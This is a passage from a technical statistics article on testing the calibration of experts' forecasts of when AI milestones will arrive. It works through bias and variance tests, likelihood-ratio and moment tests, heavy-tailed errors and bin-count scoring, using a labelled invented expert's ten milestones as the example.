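In log time, an error is a ratio, so an expert who forecasts two years for something that takes four makes the same error as one who forecasts twenty years for something that takes forty. That seems a reasonable way to compare near and distant milestones, but it doesn't suit every question. If a company has announced a release date and the only doubt is whether the release will come a few months early or late, the expert's distribution may be roughly symmetric in calendar time, and the analyst should keep it in calendar time.

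### Normal scores

Logs work neatly for a lognormal curve but not for a gamma curve or a curve with two humps. Converting the PIT value to a normal score handles any continuous shape:

z = Φ⁻¹(u) = Φ⁻¹(F(T)).

If the forecasts are calibrated, u is uniform. The normal score is at most x exactly when u is at most Φ(x), which happens with probability Φ(x), so the scores follow a standard normal distribution.

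For a normal forecast, u = Φ((T − m)/s), so applying Φ⁻¹ to u gives (T − m)/s. The normal score is therefore the standardised error, as de Raaij and Raunig (2002) point out in *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests*. For a lognormal forecast, it is the standardised error in log time. The tests below use the same formulas for both, so z can stand for either error, and early bias and overconfidence are read from it in the same way.

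Normal scores also depend less on the analyst's choice of curve. Here are the three curves that matched the same expert's answers, with the milestone arriving in year 80 or year 200.

| Curve | Ordinary z, year 80 | Normal score, year 80 | Normal score, year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 1 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 3.10 |
| Lognormal | 0.99 | 1.35 | 2.24 |
| Log-logistic | 0 | 1.28 | 1.95 |

The ordinary z for the log-logistic curve is 0 because its standard deviation is infinite, so no delay could count as an error. The three normal scores are close together for year 80 but spread out again by year 200, far beyond the last date the expert gave.

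Pernot makes a related point about chemistry, where some researchers report a standard deviation and others report only a 95% interval. An analyst can't reliably convert the interval into a standard deviation without knowing the shape of the distribution, so Pernot recommends testing how often the intervals contain the right answer instead. The same advice seems to apply to AI surveys, since they ask for quantiles. But this test can't distinguish biased forecasts from overly narrow ones.

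### Why hit rates mix up the two faults

The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the real date. For a normal forecast, an 80% interval runs from 1.28 standard deviations before the mean to 1.28 after it. Suppose the forecasts are one standard deviation early but have the right spread. The real dates are then centred one standard deviation after the forecast mean, and the hit rate is

Φ(1.28 − 1) − Φ(−1.28 − 1) = 0.61 − 0.01 = 0.60.

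Now suppose the forecasts are centred correctly but real errors are 1.52 times as large as stated. The hit rate is

Φ(1.28/1.52) − Φ(−1.28/1.52) = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

An analyst who knows only that 60% of the dates fell inside the intervals can't tell these forecasters apart. A third forecaster, who is early by one standard deviation on half the questions and late by one on the rest, also has a 60% hit rate.

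| Forecasts | Before interval | Inside | After interval | Mean of z | Variance of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| One standard deviation early | 1% | 60% | 39% | 1 | 1 |
| Centred, errors 1.52 times too large | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 2.3 |
| Early on half, late on half | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 2 |

Forecasters with low hit rates are usually advised to give wider intervals. For the forecaster who is always early, widening the intervals by 44% would raise the hit rate to 80%, but in almost every remaining miss the milestone would still arrive after the interval. Counting the misses on each side would reveal the bias, but a miss of one month would count the same as a miss of thirty years.

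Experts and novices can look equally overconfident by hit rate even when their intervals differ in both accuracy and width. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on questions about the university and the technology industry. Each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. On questions with percentages as answers, the experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much.

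McKenzie and his co-authors measured the distance from the truth but not its direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone was consistently too high or too low. Standardised errors wouldn't reveal the experts' advantage either, because halving both the errors and the stated standard deviations leaves the z values unchanged.

An expert can be both biased and overconfident. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, reanalysed a specialist's estimates of how many radar-tracked objects had gone into orbit in each of 26 years. Two or three of the true values should have fallen outside the specialist's 90% intervals, but 18 did, 12 below and 6 above. Under their model, the misses resulted from medians about 2.5 times too high and tails that were too short on both sides. Multiplying the median by a constant is equivalent to shifting its logarithm.

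The evidence for narrow tails is much stronger than the evidence for a misplaced median. By my reading of their table, the actual number was below the specialist's median in 17 of the 26 years, and 26 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time.

### Splitting the average squared error

A short piece of algebra separates the two faults. Write z̄ for the average of the n standardised errors and split each one into two parts, z = z̄ + (z − z̄). Squaring gives z̄² + 2z̄(z − z̄) + (z − z̄)². The deviations from the average sum to zero, so the middle term disappears when the analyst averages over all n milestones. This leaves

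average of z² = z̄² + V,

where V is the average squared deviation from z̄. The first term measures mean bias and the second measures the spread of the errors around it.

The normal scores of the invented expert's ten milestones are

−1.6, −0.9, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0, 2.9.

The ten standardised errors average 0.60, and their squares average 2.01, which is the sum of the squared mean (0.36) and the variance (1.65). For a calibrated expert, the squares would average about 1, so mean bias accounts for 0.36 of the 1.01 excess and extra spread for the other 0.65. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 = 9 instead of 10, the usual correction for estimating the mean from the same data, gives a variance of 1.84.

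Whether to judge an expert on V or on the average of z² depends on what the stated uncertainty should cover. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions on the reliability* (2024) sets a target of 1 for V when the errors are unbiased, and a target of 1 for the average of z² when the uncertainty should also cover bias. A timeline distribution should cover every reason the date might be wrong, including the chance that the expert is too optimistic about AI in general. The average of z² is therefore a fair standard for the forecasts as issued, and splitting it into the squared mean of z and V helps explain a failure.

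The split can't fully explain the errors, though, because an error in location goes into z̄² only if it stays the same across milestones. If it changes from milestone to milestone, as when a forecaster is early on half the questions and late on the rest, it goes into V. Errors like these may be a common source of overconfidence. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, reports experiments in which people's distributions were about as concentrated as the real-world quantities they described. People were still overconfident because they didn't spread out the probability to allow for their own uncertainty about where the distribution belonged.

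An expert could also be overconfident about milestones expected within three years and underconfident about distant ones, yet have an overall variance of z close to 1. To detect this, Pernot recommends sorting the forecasts into groups by their stated uncertainty and checking the variance of z within each group. This check is not much use with only ten milestones, because in a group of five the variance has to exceed about 2.4 before a test at the 5% level detects overconfidence.

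### Testing the mean

If the expert is calibrated and the milestones are independent, the average of n normal scores, z̄, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, so the test statistic is √n · z̄. For the invented expert it is √10 × 0.60 = 1.90, just short of the 1.96 needed to reject at the 5% level, and the two-sided p-value is 0.06.

This test uses more information than counting how many milestones arrived after their median dates. With ten milestones and forecasts that are early by half a standard deviation, it rejects calibration about 35% of the time, compared with about 15% for the count.

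The z-test of the mean standardised error assumes that the errors have a variance of 1, which is true for a calibrated expert but not for an overconfident one. If the real spread is 1.5 times the stated one and there is no mean bias, the test still rejects about 19% of the time. A rejection is therefore evidence against calibration, but not necessarily of early bias.

The analyst can test for mean bias without assuming that the forecast widths are right by estimating the variance from the data and using Student's t-test. The standard error of the average rises from 0.32 to 0.43, the test statistic falls from 1.90 to 1.40, and the p-value with nine degrees of freedom is 0.20. The average of 0.60 is weaker evidence of early bias after allowing for this expert's errors, which vary more than the forecasts implied.

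### Testing the variance

For independent normal scores with a variance of 1, the sum of squared deviations from the average follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The invented expert's sum is 16.5, with nine degrees of freedom. A calibrated expert would get a sum at least that large about 6% of the time. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only results that point to overconfidence. An analyst who would have been equally interested in distributions that were too wide should double it to about 0.11.

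A constant early bias doesn't affect this test, because subtracting the average removes it. Without that subtraction, the test is of the second moment about zero, and it compares the sum of squares with a chi-square distribution on n degrees of freedom. Here the sum is 20.1 with n = 10, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03.

That is the first result below 5%, and it comes from adding the two faults together. Early bias and overconfidence both make the squares larger, so an expert with a moderate amount of each can fail this test while passing the separate ones. But the test can miss early bias in an underconfident expert, because overstating the spread makes the squares smaller. Suppose an expert is early by 0.6 standard deviations, but the real spread is only 0.8 times the stated one. The average square is then 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the same as for a calibrated expert, so collecting more milestones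 wouldn't help.

Both chi-square tests depend heavily on the scores being normally distributed. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) uses bootstrapping instead of the chi-square test when the shape of the error distribution is unknown. Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty in the variance by repeatedly resampling the observed errors.

### Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test

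Berkowitz (2001), in *Testing Density Forecasts, with Applications to Risk Management*, developed a joint test of the mean, the variance and the independence of the normal scores. It compares how well a standard normal distribution fits the scores with how well the best-fitting alternative does. The alternative allows each score to depend on the one before:

zₜ − μ = ρ(zₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ.

A calibrated forecaster has μ = 0, ρ = 0 and a variance of 1 for the random term ε. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, where the likelihood is the probability density of the observed scores under a model. In large samples, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each quantity that the null hypothesis fixes.

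Milestones from a single survey have no natural order, so the dependence on the previous score means little for them. Setting ρ to zero in both models leaves a test of the mean and variance with two degrees of freedom, and the statistic has a simple form:

LR = n z̄² + n(V − 1 − log V).

The first term is the square of the statistic for the mean with the variance fixed at 1. The second is zero when V is 1 and grows as V moves away from 1 in either direction. For the invented expert, the terms are 3.6 and 1.5. Their sum, 5.1, is below the 5% critical value of 6.0, and the p-value is 0.08. The chi-square distribution is an approximation in small samples, and correcting for the ten outcomes here raises the p-value to about 0.10.

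The likelihood ratio can detect the combination that the second moment misses. For the expert who is early by 0.6 standard deviations with distributions that are too wide, the ratio grows by about 0.45 per milestone. Without sampling noise, it would reach the critical value at about 14 milestones.

Berkowitz designed the test for banks, which had usually checked their risk models by counting the days on which losses exceeded a stated limit. Losses should exceed a 99% limit on about one day in 100, so a year of data contains very few useful events. In simulations from an earlier working paper, *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models* (Berkowitz, 1999), the likelihood-ratio test rejected a crude model of option prices 88% of the time with 100 observations, while counting losses beyond a 95% limit never rejected it. The likelihood-ratio test also rejected the correct model 7% to 11% of the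 time, somewhat more than the intended 5%.

The test checks only for errors in the mean, variance or correlation, a weakness that matters for timelines. De Raaij and Raunig describe forecasts that are wrong in other ways and still pass. One forecaster gets every mean and standard deviation right but uses a normal distribution when the real one has fatter tails. Another gives the same standard deviation every day, which is right on average but too small in turbulent periods and too large in calm ones. In their simulations, with 500 to 4,000 observations, the test rejected such forecasts only 2% to 4% of the time.

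An AI expert would resemble the second forecaster if they gave every milestone the same spread in log time, even though some were far more predictable than others. Dowd's *A moments-based procedure for evaluating risk forecasting models* addresses the problem by combining tests of the first four moments, so it checks for lopsidedness and fat tails as well as the mean and variance.

### Knüppel's moment test

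*Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments* (Knüppel, 2015) offers a more flexible alternative to Berkowitz's test for forecasts whose errors are correlated. If a central bank forecasts July's inflation in January and August's in February, a surprise in July will probably affect both errors. Berkowitz's test allows for one pattern of correlation, and its p-values are unreliable if the real pattern is different.

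Knüppel's test compares averages of powers of the data, called raw moments, with the values that calibrated forecasts should produce. Although it could use normal scores, Knüppel prefers PIT values rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

y = √12 (u − ½).

The version that uses the first two moments has the statistic

K = n ȳ² / A + n(average of y² − 1)² / B,

where A and B are estimates of the variances of y and y² that allow for correlation between neighbouring forecasts. In large samples, K follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The analyst can add the third and fourth moments to detect skewed or otherwise misshapen forecasts.

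The reason to avoid normal scores is that tests using their higher powers are unreliable in small samples. In the simulations in Knüppel's 2011 discussion paper, tests of four moments at the 5% level rejected calibrated forecasts between 13% and 35% of the time with 200 observations when they used normal scores. The preferred versions, which used rescaled PIT values, never rejected calibrated forecasts much more than 7% of the time. However, Berkowitz's test generally had more power when the only fault was a wrong mean or a wrong variance. The simulations had at least 50 observations, and the paper suggests that an analyst with a very small sample might test only the first moment.

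For the invented expert, y averages 0.48 and y² averages 1.46. Estimating A and B from the ten values, and treating the milestones as independent, gives K = 3.2 and a p-value of 0.20. For a calibrated expert, A and B would be 1 and 0.8. Using those values instead raises K to 4.9 and lowers the p-value to 0.09, so the choice matters a great deal with ten milestones, though it would hardly matter with a thousand.

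### Why the answers differ

| Test | Statistic | p-value | Main assumption about the scores, besides independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance fixed | 1.90 | 0.06 | Normal with variance 1 |
| Mean, variance estimated | 1.40 | 0.20 | Normal with any variance |
| Variance | 16.5 | 0.06 (one-sided) | Normal with any mean |
| Second moment about zero | 20.1 | 0.03 (one-sided) | Normal with mean 0 and variance 1 |
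| Berkowitz, mean and variance | 5.1 | 0.08 | Normal with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Knüppel, first two moments | 3.2 | 0.20 | Sample large enough for the approximation |

The p-values range from 0.03 to 0.20 because the tests measure different features of the same ten numbers. The second-moment test gives the lowest p-value because it responds to both early and narrow forecasts and counts only errors that are too large. Berkowitz's test also responds to both faults, but it allows for distributions that are too wide as well as too narrow, and its critical value is higher because it estimates two quantities. Knüppel's test gives less weight to extreme outcomes. For example, the two latest milestones have normal scores of 2.0 and 2.9, but their rescaled PIT values are 1.65 and 1.73, close to the maximum possible.

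Reporting only the 0.03 would overstate the evidence, since a calibrated expert has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of even two independent tests at the 5% level. It is sensible to choose the joint likelihood-ratio test in advance and, if it rejects, to use the t-test and the variance test to describe the fault. The joint test doesn't reject for this expert. The best estimates are still that the forecasts are 0.6 standard deviations early and that the real errors are about 1.36 times as large as stated, but the 95% confidence interval for the mean bias runs from −0.4 to 1.6.

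## Small samples and heavy tails: where the normal tests fail

The variance test gave the invented expert a one-sided p-value of 0.06, and almost a third of the sum behind that result came from one milestone with a normal score of 2.9. A score that extreme suggests overconfidence more strongly if such scores are rare when an expert's distributions are about the right width. The chi-square table reflects how rare they are only if the errors are normal.

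### Where the tests assume normality

If forecasts are calibrated and continuous, their normal scores are exactly normal, whatever the shape of the forecasts. If the milestones are also independent, the chi-square tests on these scores reject a calibrated expert 5% of the time, as intended, even with only ten outcomes.

A calibrated expert's raw standardised errors may not be normally distributed. Suppose the expert gives every milestone an exponential distribution. The standardised errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but none can fall below −1 and a few are very large. *Evaluation of Robust Confidence Interval for the Standard Deviation under Non-Normality*, by Oppong Kyeremeh and Henderson, cites a 2006 simulation by Douglas Bonett that covers this case. With 25 outcomes, a two-sided variance test at the 5% level would wrongly reject the expert's calibration 28% of the time. Converting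 the same forecasts to normal scores brings the rate back to 5%.

The analyst must assume normality again to identify which fault an expert has. The variance test subtracts the average score, so it checks whether the expert's distributions are the right width apart from any constant bias. An expert can have the right width in this sense and still be miscalibrated, so the remaining errors are not guaranteed to be normal.

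Student's t distribution is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than the normal distribution, and the tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. Suppose an expert's normal scores follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have a variance of 1. The expert has no mean bias or variance bias. The expert's 80% intervals contain 84% of the real dates, slightly more than they should, but milestones arrive after the 99.9% dates about five times as often as the stated 0.1%. The expert's forecasts need heavier tails, and widening every distribution would make the middle less accurate.

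### Why the variance test fails and the mean test mostly doesn't

For n independent errors with variance σ², the sample variance s² itself varies from one set of milestones to the next. Its sampling variance is

Var(s²) = σ⁴ (2/(n − 1) + k/n),

where k is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. It is the average fourth power of the errors, measured in standard deviations from their mean, minus 3. For normal errors k is 0, and the chi-square test allows only for the first term.

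For a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the excess kurtosis k is 6. With ten milestones, the two terms are 0.22 and 0.60, so the variance of the sample variance is about 3.7 times its value under normality. Sample variances therefore spread nearly twice as widely as they would for normal data, and too many exceed the critical value.

Collecting more milestones doesn't fix this. Both terms shrink at nearly the same rate, so the ratio rises slightly, from 3.7 towards 4. In *Robust confidence interval for a residual standard deviation*, Bonett (2005) describes the matching confidence interval as hypersensitive to small departures from normality and says larger samples don't help. According to Minitab's technical paper on its statistical software, *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test*, when the data aren't normal, the chi-square method becomes less accurate as the sample grows.

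Heavy tails affect tests of the mean much less than tests of the variance. The variance of an average is σ²/n whatever the kurtosis, and the central limit theorem brings its distribution closer to normal as outcomes accumulate. George Box drew this contrast in his 1953 paper *Non-normality and tests on variances*. He had been analysing tests of rubber and plastic, where a sample's breaking strength depended on its weakest point and so was unlikely to be normal. He recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Box, 1981) that the paper was the first to use the word "robust" for a test that is insensitive to violations of its assumptions.

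Oppong Kyeremeh and Henderson drew 10,000 samples of each size from several distributions and counted how often the chi-square 95% interval contained the true standard deviation. Each interval that missed it corresponds to a false rejection by a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Distribution of errors | False rejections, 10 outcomes | False rejections, 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 5% |
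| Double exponential (Laplace) | 16% | 21% |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 0.8 | 30% | 45% |
| Beta with most values near its two ends | 0.6% | 0.01% |

The lognormal row applies to an analyst who uses raw standardised errors for skewed timelines. With ten outcomes, the test would flag a calibrated expert as underconfident 20% of the time and overconfident 10% of the time. Much of a lognormal's variance comes from rare long delays, and most sets of ten milestones contain none of them. When errors have very light tails, as in the last row, the test hardly ever rejects, so it can miss real overconfidence.

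Comparing experts with each other raises the same difficulty. Boos and Brownie (2004), in *Comparing Variances and Other Measures of Dispersion*, calculate the large-sample error rates when k is 2, which means the tails are only moderately heavy. A one-sided test of whether one group has a larger variance than another gives false alarms 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A test for any difference in variance among five groups gives them 32% of the time. An analyst who ranked five experts by the spread of their scores would often find differences that don't exist.

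Analysts also shouldn't use the variance test to choose between the mean test that assumes a variance of 1 and the t-test, which doesn't. The variance test is more sensitive to heavy tails than the mean tests are, and Box compared a similar two-step procedure to sending out a rowing boat to see whether the sea is calm enough for an ocean liner. If the analyst doubts the forecast widths, it is safer to use the t-test from the start.

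### What one late milestone can do

Without the score of 2.9, the invented expert's sample variance falls from 1.84 to 1.33, and the p-value rises from 0.06 to 0.22. This doesn't justify dropping the score. If an expert is overconfident, we should expect some milestones to arrive far later than forecast, and removing those outcomes would make almost anyone look calibrated.

The result also depends on the fitted tail. Suppose the tenth milestone was the one with answers of 10, 20 and 40 years, and it arrived in year 200. The three curves fitted to those answers give different normal scores, and therefore different p-values.

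| Tenth milestone | Normal score | Variance of all scores | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.90 | 1.84 | 0.06 |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 3.10 | 1.94 | 0.04 |
| Lognormal | 2.24 | 1.54 | 0.13 |
| Log-logistic | 1.95 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Dropped | none | 1.33 | 0.22 |

The test rejects at the 5% level under the gamma curve but not under the other two, although the expert's answers and the real date are the same each time. An analyst should therefore report the variance test under several plausible tails. If it rejects under only one of them, the evidence for overconfidence comes mostly from the choice of curve.

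An outlier can also hide a mean bias. Suppose another expert gives normal forecasts, and the first nine milestones have standardised errors of −0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.1. The average is 0.8, and the t-test rejects zero bias with a p-value of 0.016. The tenth forecast has a standard deviation of six months, and the milestone arrives three and a half years after the mean, so its error is 7. The average error rises to 1.42, but the p-value also rises, to 0.06, because the late arrival increases the estimated standard deviation by a larger factor than the average. If the tenth error grew without limit, the t statistic would approach 1, which is far from significant.

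### How much ten outcomes can detect

Even when all the assumptions hold, a test on ten outcomes can reliably detect only large biases. If the scores have variance 1, their average has a standard error of 1/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true bias is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so the smallest bias it can detect with that power is 2.80/√n, or 0.89 standard deviations for ten milestones. Detecting a bias of 0.5 standard deviations takes (2.80/0.5)², or about 31, independent outcomes, and more if the milestones share causes.

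The table gives comparable figures for other tests. All assume normal errors, and the variance test is one-sided.

| Test | Fault detected with 80% power, 10 outcomes | Outcomes needed for a smaller fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance fixed at 1 | Early by 0.9 standard deviations | 31 for a bias of 0.5 |
| t-test | Early by 1.0 standard deviations | 34 for a bias of 0.5 |
| Sign test | Early by 1.4 standard deviations | A little over 50 for a bias of 0.5 |
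| Variance | Errors 1.8 times the stated size | 19 for errors 1.5 times the stated size |

The figure of 19 outcomes for the variance test is sensitive to heavy tails. If the errors had an excess kurtosis of 6 and the analyst raised the critical value to allow for it, the test would need roughly 75 outcomes.

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. With ten outcomes, the first test rejects only if the average score is at least 0.62 from zero. If an expert's forecasts are 0.3 standard deviations early, any estimate that leads the test to reject for early bias will be at least twice the true size.

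Ten is a realistic number of test questions. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) describes the questions used in the 49 expert studies mentioned earlier. Each expert in the analysis answered between 7 and 21 questions with known answers, and 21 of the studies used exactly ten.

### Simulating from the stated forecasts

An analyst can avoid the chi-square table by simulating what calibration would look like for a particular expert:

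1. Draw a date for each milestone from the expert's own distribution.
2. Calculate the chosen statistic, such as the variance of the raw standardised errors, from the simulated dates.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Find the share of simulations in which the statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The method allows for skewed forecasts and small samples, and it works for statistics with no published table. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses a similar approach, called a surrogate data procedure, to test forecasts of technology costs. The forecasts for each technology overlap in time and their errors aren't independent, so the study simulates many data sets like the real one and runs the same analysis on each.

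Simulation still depends on the fitted tails. If a gamma curve makes a 200-year wait almost impossible, the simulated dates will almost never include one. For normal scores, simulation just reproduces the chi-square table, because calibrated scores are already normal. Testing width separately from bias requires another assumption, such as that every forecast is early by the same number of years or by the same ratio.

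### Sign, binomial and other exact tests

The sign test, which is the earlier comparison of late arrivals with coin tosses, needs only the medians, so its result doesn't depend on the curve or the size of a miss. In the example where an error of 7 hid the bias from the t-test, nine of the ten milestones arrived late, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.02. For the original invented expert, seven of ten were late, and the p-value is 0.34.

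This robustness reduces power when errors are normal. In large samples, the sign test then needs about 57% more outcomes than the t-test for the same power, compared with only about 4% more when errors follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Small samples reduce its power further because the cutoff is stricter than intended. With ten milestones, an expert fails only if the split is at least nine to one, which happens to a calibrated expert only 2% of the time.

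A binomial test can check the intervals in the same way. Four of the invented expert's milestones fell outside their 80% intervals, compared with an expected two. A calibrated expert would have four or more misses about 12% of the time. The test is exact if the milestones are independent, and it doesn't depend on the fitted tails. But like any hit rate, the result doesn't show whether the forecasts were too early or the intervals too narrow.

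Nane and Cooke's test based on the continuous ranked probability score is also exact for any number of independent outcomes. For a PIT value u, their version of the score equals 1/3 − u + u². Multiplying this by 4 and subtracting 1/3 gives (2u − 1)². If u is uniform between 0 and 1, so is |2u − 1|, and the sum of the rescaled scores over n milestones is a sum of n squared uniform variables. Mathematicians had already worked out the distribution of this sum while studying the overlap between a cube and a ball.

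The invented expert's sum is 4.86, against an expected 3.33, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.06. Each milestone can add at most 1 to this sum, whereas squared normal scores have no upper limit. Changing the last PIT value from 0.998 to 0.98 therefore raises the p-value only to 0.07, while the second-moment test's p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10. Nane and Cooke's test is useful for checking whether one extreme tail value explains a result, but it is a poor general test because it doesn't measure the direction of errors.

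### Adjusting for heavy tails

Box's approach keeps the chi-square test but reduces its degrees of freedom to match the true sampling variance of s². Minitab gives the formula as

r = 2n / (k + 2n/(n − 1)).

For normal errors, r is n − 1. If k is 6 and n is 10, r falls from 9 to about 2.4, and the hypothetical expert's p-value rises from 0.06 to about 0.15.

It is hard to estimate k from a small sample. The usual small-sample estimate from the invented expert's ten scores is −0.35, which suggests slightly light tails and would make the test more likely to reject. Without a small-sample correction, the excess kurtosis of ten numbers can't exceed 5.1, however extreme one of them is, so it can't reach 6, the value for a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. In Minitab's simulations of a later adjustment by Bonett, 20 observations were enough for normal or light tails, but moderately heavy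 tails required at least 80 and heavy tails at least 200.

Another approach is to replace the normal distribution with a Student t distribution. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one for forecasts of technology costs. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady trend, and estimated the trend and the yearly volatility from the previous m years. If E is the error of a forecast τ years ahead and K is the estimated volatility, then

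E / (K √(τ + τ²/m))

follows a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The τ under the square root comes from yearly shocks that accumulate, and τ²/m from uncertainty about the trend. The tails are heavy because K is itself an estimate, and when K happens to be too small, an ordinary error looks enormous.

If a forecaster estimates the trend and volatility from five years of changes, the average squared error of a forecast ten years ahead is 60 times the estimated yearly variance. If the forecaster knew both exactly, it would be only ten times the yearly variance. An expert who judges the uncertainty of an AI timeline from a few past milestones is in a similar position, so their standardised errors are likely to have heavy tails even if the underlying surprises are normally distributed.

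Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. After allowing for some correlation between successive cost changes, they found a good match and little evidence of still heavier tails. The result may not carry over to AI milestones, because they had excluded 13 technologies without a statistically significant improvement and because cost data don't include breakthroughs that never happen.

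Fitting a t distribution to an expert's scores reduces the influence of outliers. With 5 degrees of freedom, the invented expert's score of 2.9 gets about half the weight of a score near the centre. The estimated bias moves only from 0.60 to 0.58, so the evidence of early bias doesn't depend much on the latest milestone. But ten outcomes are too few to estimate the degrees of freedom, so the analyst has to assume a value and should try several.

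The bootstrap resamples the observed scores, so it seems to avoid any assumption about the shape of their distribution. For a test of width, the analyst should first rescale the scores to have a variance of 1, so that the resamples come from a distribution in which the null hypothesis is true. Boos and Brownie stress the same requirement for comparisons between groups, where they found that the bootstrap had more power than the kurtosis adjustment.

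However, the bootstrap can't produce an outcome more extreme than any in the sample. In the running example, 35% of resamples of ten would leave out the score of 2.9. freerangestats.info's *Actual coverage of confidence intervals for standard deviation* (2016) tested the method on real weekly incomes, which have a long upper tail, and found that it needed a sample of around 20,000 to give reliable 95% intervals for the standard deviation. Timelines may have less heavy tails than incomes, but a bootstrap interval from ten milestones still deserves little trust.

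### Cooke's bin-count test

Roger Cooke's test of what he calls statistical accuracy uses nothing except the quantiles that the expert gave. Three quantiles divide the possible dates into four bins, and the test compares the share of outcomes in each bin, sᵢ, with the stated probability, pᵢ. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the statistic for N questions as

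2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where empty bins contribute zero. In large samples with independent outcomes, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are quantiles. This is the chi-square test that Rongen and colleagues compared with the tests of uniformity.

| Range of dates | Expected outcomes | Invented expert's outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 10% date | 1 | 1 |
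| From the 10% to the 50% date | 4 | 2 |
| From the 50% to the 90% date | 4 | 4 |
| After the 90% date | 1 | 3 |

The statistic is 3.8, and the chi-square table with three degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.28. Adding up the exact probabilities of all sets of counts with a statistic of at least 3.8 gives 0.36. The approximation is rough with ten outcomes, though at the 5% level it would reject a calibrated expert only about 6% of the time here. An analyst can use the exact calculation instead.

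Cooke notes that a common rule of thumb requires at least five expected outcomes per bin, though practitioners often relax this to one. Ten questions with 5% and 95% quantiles give only half an expected outcome in each outer bin. He says ten questions can identify only gross differences between experts, and he defends the number as a compromise that avoids overburdening them. His method uses the p-value as a score for weighting experts' forecasts rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

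The test gives the same result whether the tenth milestone has a PIT value of 0.98 or 0.998, so the shape of the fitted tail does not affect it. However, it discards information and so has less power. If an expert's errors are normal and 1.5 times as large as stated, it rejects calibration about 23% of the time with ten outcomes, compared with 49% for a two-sided variance test. Small changes near the edge of a bin can also change the result considerably. If one milestone had arrived just before its 90% date instead of just after, with a PIT value of 0.89 instead of 0.933, the p-value would rise from 0.28 to 0.53.

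Rongen and colleagues compared the three tests of uniformity, the bin count and Nane and Cooke's score on the 530 experts in the 49 studies. The five measures ranked the experts similarly, mainly because so many did badly on all of them. Among experts who passed both tests in a pair, the two rankings usually agreed poorly, unless both were tests of uniformity. The choice of test therefore matters least for identifying very poor calibration and most for choosing among experts who seem fairly well calibrated.

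The researchers also used each of the five measures to weight the experts, then scored the combined forecasts with all five. When every expert could receive some weight, most differences between the measures were not statistically significant. The choice of measure mattered more under a procedure that typically gave all the weight to one or two people. With few test questions, spreading the weight more widely seems safer, since the measure used may determine who appears to be the best expert.

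### How heavy experts' tails are

In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Cooke found extremely heavy tails in experts' point forecasts. He collected 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels, divided each error by the true value, and plotted the running average of these relative errors. For a thin-tailed distribution the running average settles down, but here very large errors kept appearing and pushing it up. The running average for each panel's median forecasts behaved the same way, even after he removed questions with true values below 0.1.

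A follow-up paper, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026), concludes that analysts should combine experts' probability distributions and never average their point estimates. In the 49 studies, the average of the experts' medians missed by 1,472 times the true value on average, while the median of their equally weighted combined distribution missed by 3.8 times. A few extremely large answers can dominate an average of medians, but they have little effect on the median of a combined distribution.

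These results don't show that standardised errors have equally heavy tails. Dividing by the true value produces very large numbers when that value is small, and Cooke's own example of a fat-tailed distribution is the reciprocals of ordinary random numbers. An expert who misses by a factor of 1,000 can still be calibrated if the stated distribution was wide enough. Waiting times for AI milestones also cover a much narrower range than the quantities in these studies, and taking logarithms would shrink many of the extreme values.

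*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* is a more useful guide to the size of the problem. It analyses 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts, and fits a family of curves in which a shape parameter of 2 gives the normal distribution and 1 gives the double exponential. Most of the fitted values lie between 0.9 and 1.6, which corresponds to an excess kurtosis between about 0.6 and 4. With ten outcomes, the sampling variance of s² would then be 1.25 to 2.8 times its value under a normal distribution. In large samples, a one-sided variance test at the 5% level would give false alarms 7% to 17% of the time.

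That range is less extreme than the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, but it comes from how far individual judgments lie from the consensus. It doesn't include errors that a whole group shares, and errors measured against real dates could have heavier or lighter tails.

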